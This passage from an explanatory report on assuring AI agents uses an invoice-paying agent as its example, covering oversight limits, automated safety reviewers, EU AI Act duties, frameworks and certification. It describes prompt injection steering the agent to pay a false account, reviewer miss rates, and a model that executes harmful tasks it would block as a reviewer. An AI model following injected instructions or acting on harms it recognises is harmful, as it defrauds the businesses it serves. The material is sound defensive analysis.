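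An attacker can also exploit the clerk's limited time by sending a hundred plausible invoices for 2,100 euros and hiding the important one among them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited and argues that escalating too many actions can make a system less safe. A guard should therefore limit how much it escalates. The invoice company, for example, could cap how many requests one supplier can add to the queue each day. Requests beyond the cap should wait, because releasing them automatically would let the attacker's invoices through without review.

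The company can test both the three minutes and the detection rate, which are assumptions. In Yan's experiment, participants who approved every action spent about eight seconds on each. At that speed, the clerk would finish the 150 approvals in 20 minutes, and the company would see this in the payment log. To measure detection, the company can mix false requests into the queue and have the payment service discard any that the clerk approves. If the clerk catches 27 out of 30, the measured rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 73% to 98%. The company should also count the genuine payments that the clerk rejects. Yan's participants refused about 6% of the actions that the task required. At that rate, the clerk would delay about nine of the 150 payments each month.

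The finding then has two parts. The property "no payment above 2,000 euros goes out without the clerk's approval" is enforced. The property "the clerk catches wrong payments" is measured if the company has tested whether the clerk does so, and delegated until it has.

### When to involve a person

A person can use knowledge that isn't in any database. Someone in the purchasing department may know that a new supplier belongs to a colleague's friend. A clerk can also phone a supplier, find out why it has sold its invoices to a finance company, and decide how to handle a case the rules don't cover.

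Oversight has helped in at least one experiment with manipulative web pages, such as pages that steer visitors into sharing more data than they intend. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants did some tasks alone and oversaw an agent on others. Oversight helped them avoid the manipulation in 14 of 16 tasks, but it placed demands on their attention. Part of the benefit may have come from the agent itself, since the comparison was with people working alone.

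Two other arguments for human oversight do not depend on catching more errors. A small supplier whose payments the company freezes can reasonably expect a decision from someone who can listen to an objection and change the outcome. And a manager who sets the agent's limits and accepts the remaining risk can be held responsible in a way a program cannot. The law also requires human oversight for some AI systems. But these arguments support giving a person real authority, and a clerk has very little when deciding in eight seconds without the account number.

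Relying on people is hardest to justify when they must make frequent, quick decisions on poor information. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* includes human weakness among its security principles, and warns that a user may allow a malicious program without understanding the prompt and an administrator may write a policy that permits too much. Removing the clerk would therefore not remove human error, because people also write the rules. But the people writing rules can at least work without the pressure of waiting invoices and have a colleague check the result.

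A sensible division would have the payment service check account numbers and totals, and the clerk review the few cases that need judgement. If the clerk's approval is the only safeguard against paying a false account, the company is relying on a person to make a comparison that software does better.

### Automated reviewers

Several developers now use a second model to decide whether to allow most of the actions a user would otherwise be asked to approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such reviewer. Ordinary rules allow harmless actions, such as reading a file. For the rest, a model makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking, and anything it flags gets a slower second review. The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results, so the agent cannot persuade it with explanations and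 hidden text in a document does not reach it directly. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user.

In August, Anthropic made this the default for most Claude Code plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Its main evidence is the experiment with 1,053 testers, in which the reviewer judged the same commands:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed |
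|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The reviewer stopped 937 commands, or 89%. Adding the testers' refusals would have raised the total to 943. The testers refused only 5% of the commands the reviewer missed, compared with 14% of all the commands, so testers and reviewer tended to miss the same ones.

The reviewer does worse on subtler cases. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real actions that exceeded an agent's instructions (95% confidence interval about 9% to 30%). It wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but treated something the user had said earlier as permission. Anthropic advises against using it in place of careful human review when the stakes are high.

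Anthropic also reports that none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded with the reviewer on. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, ran that test, but only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's newest models without the reviewer. The result is therefore better evidence of the models' resistance than of the reviewer's effectiveness. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that automated review is better than constant prompts but wants more independent confirmation. He doubts that any reviewer could stop an agent from following ordinary-looking setup instructions that install a malicious package.

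A model can be more cautious as a reviewer than as an agent. *SEAM* (2026) tested models that operate a computer through its screen. Asked whether to stop or proceed on 450 harmful tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash answered "stop" on 405. As the agent, it carried out 202 of the same tasks, including 164 that it would have stopped as a reviewer. Blocking those would have left 38, compared with about 20 if its errors in the two roles had been independent. The company can test on its own invoices whether a reviewer from another developer does better. The test needs to include genuine invoices, since a reviewer that always answers "stop" would get a perfect score on harmful tasks.

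Anthropic's design would also need to change before it could protect the invoice agent. Its reviewer never sees tool results, so it would see a request to pay 1,450 euros to account 93, but not that the register lists account 07. The account rule already covers that case, so an automated reviewer is more useful for the agent's free-text emails, where it could hold back a message that mentions another supplier's discount. The company would have to record that protection as measured.

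## Find out what law and standards require, and of whom

The invoice company can decide how carefully its clerk reviews payments, because the EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for certain uses of AI. If an electricity supplier used a similar agent to decide which households may pay their bills in instalments, the Act would impose requirements including human oversight, logs and risk management. An assessor therefore needs to know which rules apply to an agent, whether they bind its provider or its deployer, and whether they require a result, a process or a document.

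### When an agent counts as high-risk

Apart from its bans, the Act's strictest rules for AI systems apply to those it classes as high-risk. These are AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, and systems whose provider intends them for a use listed in Annex III. The annex covers eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply that list. They are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Four of their points matter for agents:

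- The provider's intended purpose determines the classification, and sales material counts as evidence of it. If a vendor promotes an agent for almost any task, a line in the terms of service excluding high-risk uses is not enough.
- Human approval does not change the classification. The electricity supplier's agent would be high-risk even if a clerk confirmed every decision.
- Agents that work together towards a high-risk purpose count as one system, so a provider cannot avoid the rules by splitting the work among them.
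- A provider can claim an exemption for narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, but not if the system profiles people.

Annex III doesn't include paying suppliers, so the invoice agent is not high-risk. A change to its job could make it so:

| What the agent does | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pays suppliers' invoices | No | Annex III lists no such use |
| Flags invoices that look forged | No | Annex III doesn't list this use, and its rule on credit checks exempts fraud detection |
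| Rates corporate customers' creditworthiness from their balance sheets | No | The rule on credit checks covers only natural persons |
| Decides which households may pay for electricity in instalments | Yes | It evaluates people's creditworthiness for an essential service |
| Rates freelance designers and ends contracts with the weakest | Probably | Annex III covers decisions about work-related contracts |

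Sole traders are a difficult case because the European Commission counts them as natural persons even in their business dealings, yet one of its examples excludes a credit score that uses only their business data. A company that wants its agent to rate small suppliers should get legal advice first.

### What the Act requires of high-risk systems

A provider is generally the organisation that develops a system or has it developed, so the invoice company is probably both provider and deployer of the agent it built. A company that buys a finished agent is normally only a deployer. But it can become a provider by using a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose or by building an agent to sift job applications (Data Protection Report, *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?*, 2026).

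The table summarises the main duties in Articles 9 to 15, 19, 26 and 86 of the Act.

| Duty | Main property | Provider | Deployer | What the Act calls for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Safety | Identify foreseeable risks, reduce them and test the measures | Monitor use and report serious problems | A process |
| Logging | Accountability | Build in automatic logs | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | A technical feature and a record |
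| Transparency | Transparency | Supply instructions that state the system's limits | Tell people that AI is involved in a decision about them, and explain the decision on request | Documents and explanations |
| Human oversight | Safety | Build in ways to override and stop the system | Assign competent people with enough authority | A technical feature and a process |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Robustness | Reach a level that suits the purpose, and declare the accuracy | Follow the instructions | A result |

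The last row comes closest to a performance requirement, but the Act sets no error rate. A provider could declare that its agent decides correctly in 97% of test cases and argue that this suits the purpose. Whether or not the regulator agreed, the finding would still be "measured".

The other duties also allow weak safeguards. The Act requires logs but not a hash chain, so a provider could comply with a log that an administrator can edit. Overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias, but the experiments on human reviewers suggest that awareness alone will not help them catch many errors. If a refused household asks for an explanation, the electricity supplier should not just pass on the model's stated reasoning, which may omit what changed the decision.

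Privacy has no separate row because the Act leaves most of it to the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. The GDPR already applies to the invoice company because its supplier register contains sole traders' bank details.

Before a high-risk system goes into use, the provider must also declare that it conforms to the Act, attach a CE mark and register it in an EU database. For most uses in Annex III, the provider assesses conformity itself, so a CE mark on an instalment agent would not show that anyone outside the provider had tested it.

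### Postponed dates and missing standards

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems. The duties for Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

Systems already in use on those dates must comply only if their design later changes significantly, except that systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. If the electricity supplier starts using its agent in November 2027, it could avoid the duties for years. But agents' models change often, and the supplier could face a dispute over whether replacing its agent's model is a significant change.

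One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, which a European standards body writes at the Commission's request, is legally presumed to meet the corresponding duty. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard in October 2026, on quality management, which covers how a provider organises its work. They are still working on the rest, so there is not yet a standard for how robust an agent has to be.

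### Duties that already apply to the invoice agent

Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, including some duties for systems that are not high-risk. If the invoice agent writes to suppliers' staff, the company must design it so that they know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The agent's free-text replies probably also need a machine-readable mark identifying them as AI-generated. Providers that put such systems on the market before August have until 2 December 2026 to add the mark. For privacy, the company might instead adopt standard messages that ordinary software fills in. These would not need the mark, because no model writes them.

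Neither duty affects where the money goes. The company can comply fully with the AI Act while its agent pays account 93.

### Frameworks for agents

Outside the EU's rules, the company can choose among several voluntary frameworks. In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched what it describes as the first governance framework written specifically for agentic AI. Glassman (2026), in *Agentic AI Governance Doesn’t Have to Be Complicated*, describes what it recommends:

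1. Choose a suitable task, then limit the agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data.
2. Set checkpoints where a person has to approve an action.
3. Apply technical controls throughout the agent's life, including baseline tests and a list of services it may use.
4. Inform and train the people who use the agent.

A company can follow the first and third recommendations by enforcing properties, for example with a harness that runs only five tools. But it could also follow the first by telling the model not to use other tools, so an assessor should ask how the company implemented each recommendation.

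NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is broader and applies to any AI system. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. In February, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley published a profile that applies the same structure to agents. NIST's own work on agents so far covers identity, authorisation and the practices for control incidents that it published with NSA and CISA.

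The table compares these frameworks with two standards that companies can be audited against and with California's rules on automated decisions.

| Instrument | Status | For whom | What it calls for | Properties covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's framework | Voluntary, January 2026 | Organisations that deploy agents | Limits, approvals, tests and training | Mainly safety, accountability and transparency |
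| NIST's framework | Voluntary, 2023 | Providers and deployers | A process for managing risk | All five, without thresholds |
| Berkeley's profile | Voluntary, February 2026 | Organisations that develop or deploy agents | NIST's process adapted to agents | Mainly risks specific to agents |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, with certification, 2023 | Any organisation that develops or uses AI | A management system | None directly |
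| AIUC-1 | Voluntary, with independent audits | Companies that offer agents | Safeguards and evidence that they work | Mainly safety, robustness, accountability and privacy |
| California's rules | Binding from 1 January 2027 | Covered businesses that automate significant decisions about people | Notices, explanations and choices for those people | Mainly transparency and privacy |

California's rules define human involvement more precisely than most frameworks. The reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it alongside other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A clerk who sees only "details verified" would fail the second condition. A system can fall outside California's rules if its reviewer meets all three conditions, whereas in the EU human approval doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk. California's rules would not cover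 an agent that only pays companies' invoices. The state also has binding duties for developers of the most advanced models, but these do not make a customer's agent safe to use.

Glassman argues that the frameworks do not compete, because they all come down to what an agent may do, who answers for it, how someone can stop it and how the business proves all this. She advised a company whose customer service agent had a generous refund budget but no single owner. Refunds crept up for weeks because each team assumed another was watching. A named owner, a ceiling and a weekly report solved the problem.

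Her four questions are a good start for the invoice company, but the answers would reveal little about how often the agent misreads an invoice or what it tells other suppliers. She is also too optimistic about high-risk systems in the EU when she says that a company that can answer the questions has done most of what any framework requires. According to Data Protection Report, a provider's duties there concern the specific product and include detailed technical documentation, and good general risk management is only a helpful foundation.

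### What a certificate shows

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines through which an organisation manages its use of AI. An auditor checks, among other things, that the organisation assesses risks, assigns responsibilities, reviews its own work and corrects problems. The standard does not specify how often an agent may fail.

Suppose the invoice company applies for certification before it has added the account rule. Its risk register lists "agent pays a false account", names the finance manager as responsible and schedules a fix for the spring. The auditor finds the process in order and the company gets its certificate, but in February, before the fix, the agent pays 1,450 euros to account 93.

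The certificate was accurate, since the company had a working process for finding and treating risks. Such a certificate is useful evidence when a property is delegated to the company, but it doesn't show that the agent itself has any of the five properties. A buyer should also read the certificate's scope, which might cover a vendor's software development but not the product being sold.

Even an accurate audit finding helps only if someone acts on it. Observer gives the example of Barings, a British bank that collapsed in 1995 after its trader Nick Leeson had concealed losses of about 827 million pounds. Leeson also ran the office that recorded and settled his trades. Internal auditors had flagged this dual role the year before, but management did not deal with it promptly.

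AIUC-1 applies more directly to the agent itself, with requirements for data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society that independent auditors verify. JPMorgan Chase and Microsoft contributed to the standard, and insurers have begun to base policies on it. An auditor who tests the agent and finds no leak gives the buyer a measured result for the version and settings tested, while one who confirms that the payment service rejects unregistered accounts provides evidence of an enforced property. The audit report is more useful than the certificate because it shows which kind of evidence the auditor collected.

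Insurance might make such standards stricter. Insurers made multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) a condition of cyber insurance, and companies that wanted cover installed it. Insurers could also require an account rule before covering an agent that makes payments. But, as Observer notes, companies also have reasons to settle for weak standards and underreport incidents.

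### Graded assurance levels

Certificates in aviation show much more about a product. Aircraft software and car safety use graded levels, which require more evidence when a failure could cause more harm. Al-Refai and colleagues propose similar levels for agents. At present, there is no common scale for comparing test results for an agent that manages a power grid with those for an agent that flies a drone. With shared levels, an engineer or regulator in one field could judge evidence from the other.

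The aviation standard DO-178C shows what a level demands:

| Level | Worst effect of a software failure | Objectives to meet |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 |
| C | Major | 62 |
| D | Minor | 26 |
| E | None | 0 |

For example, developers must trace code back to a requirement and show that tests cover each requirement. At level A, they must also show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. For the invoice agent's account, amount and daily rules, four tests would show this: one payment that satisfies all three rules, and three that each break a different rule.

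A language model does not fit this scheme. Nobody can trace any one of its billions of numbers to a requirement such as "read the total, not the price before tax". The code that runs the model is fairly short and does almost the same calculations for every input, so a single invoice could run nearly all of it without showing how the model would read the next invoice. The requirements are also incomplete, because nobody can describe every layout an invoice might have. If the company rents the model, it also cannot inspect how the provider built it.

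Functional safety, the engineering of systems that must prevent accidents, also uses numerical targets. Under the standard IEC 61508, a protective function that seldom has to act must fail less than once in 1,000 demands to reach the third of four levels, and less than once in 10,000 to reach the fourth. By the earlier calculation, demonstrating these rates for the invoice agent would take about 3,000 and 30,000 error-free runs, respectively. Those runs would not cover an attacker who picks the one email that works. Test results alone also would not qualify the agent for either level, because IEC 61508 prescribes how developers must build the software.

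Engineers can avoid part of the problem by assigning the demanding level to a separate component. Al-Refai and colleagues describe robots in which a verified controller takes over when a learned one leaves the conditions for which engineers validated it. For the invoice agent, the payment service could be that component, since its three comparisons are simple enough for a demanding level. The model could then have a lower one. This works only for harms the separate component can detect, so a good forgery of a genuine order would still get through.

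The proposal also needs people to agree on how serious a failure would be. That is feasible for an agent that can lose at most 20,000 euros a day, but hard for a general assistant whose next task is unknown. The aviation and car industries took decades to agree on their levels. Recognition across borders is also an open question, as Biometric Update notes about proposals for an international agreement on AI safeguards.

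### Fixed requirements or flexible duties

A law could require every payment agent to check account numbers against a register. An inspector could test this in minutes, and companies would know when they had complied. But fixed requirements can become outdated or miss new technology. In July, the European Union added a list of technology codes for the bodies that assess AI systems, and the list includes agentic AI only as an example of "other emerging AI technologies".

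Flexible duties avoid this problem but are harder to enforce. The AI Act originally obliged providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The Omnibus replaced this with a duty to take measures that support AI literacy, because the original was a burden, particularly for smaller companies, and did not suit every organisation. The new duty is easier to meet, but it is unclear whether an hour of video training would satisfy it.

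The AI Act combines the two approaches by putting general duties in the law and details in standards. Experts can update the details without a new law, but late standards can delay the duties themselves, as they did here. According to Biometric Update, the World Bank has advised governments not to wait for standards to mature. Without standards, though, each provider has to guess what a regulator will accept, which is easier for a large company with its own lawyers.

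Strict, broad requirements before release could also burden small developers and delay legitimate security research. The legal scholar Federico Fusco therefore proposes extra duties only for models that combine serious hacking abilities with foreseeable exposure. For agents, it seems sensible to set fixed requirements for things that ordinary software can check, such as account numbers and separate credentials, and to keep flexible duties for matters of judgement, such as what an email may disclose.

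### Providers or deployers

The case for placing the main burden on providers is that they know the system best and can fix a fault for all their customers at once. A small company that rents a model cannot retrain it. The AI Act largely follows this reasoning for high-risk systems.

But only the deployer knows which accounts the agent can reach and how much harm a mistake would do. Observer argues that a company remains responsible for how it uses a model it buys. If a bank's agent moves money without authority, the bank has to answer to its clients and regulators. The article adds that large buyers can use contracts to demand relevant independent tests, evidence after an incident, and the right to suspend an agent until the vendor fixes a problem. The invoice company has little bargaining power, but it may benefit if vendors adopt the terms that large buyers demand.

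Neither the model developer nor the invoice company can prevent every failure alone, so each should be responsible for the failures it can prevent. The developer should test how often the model obeys hidden instructions, and the invoice company should restrict which accounts the agent can pay. To do this, each must give the other the information it needs.

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, if the electricity supplier turns a general-purpose agent into one that decides on instalments, it takes over the provider's duties. The original provider must then help with information and technical access, unless it clearly ruled out such a change in advance. Suppliers of components for a high-risk system must also agree in writing with its provider what information and access they will give. The Omnibus added fines for breaching these obligations, so an electricity supplier that lacks the information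 to assess its agent will not have to rely on its contract alone.
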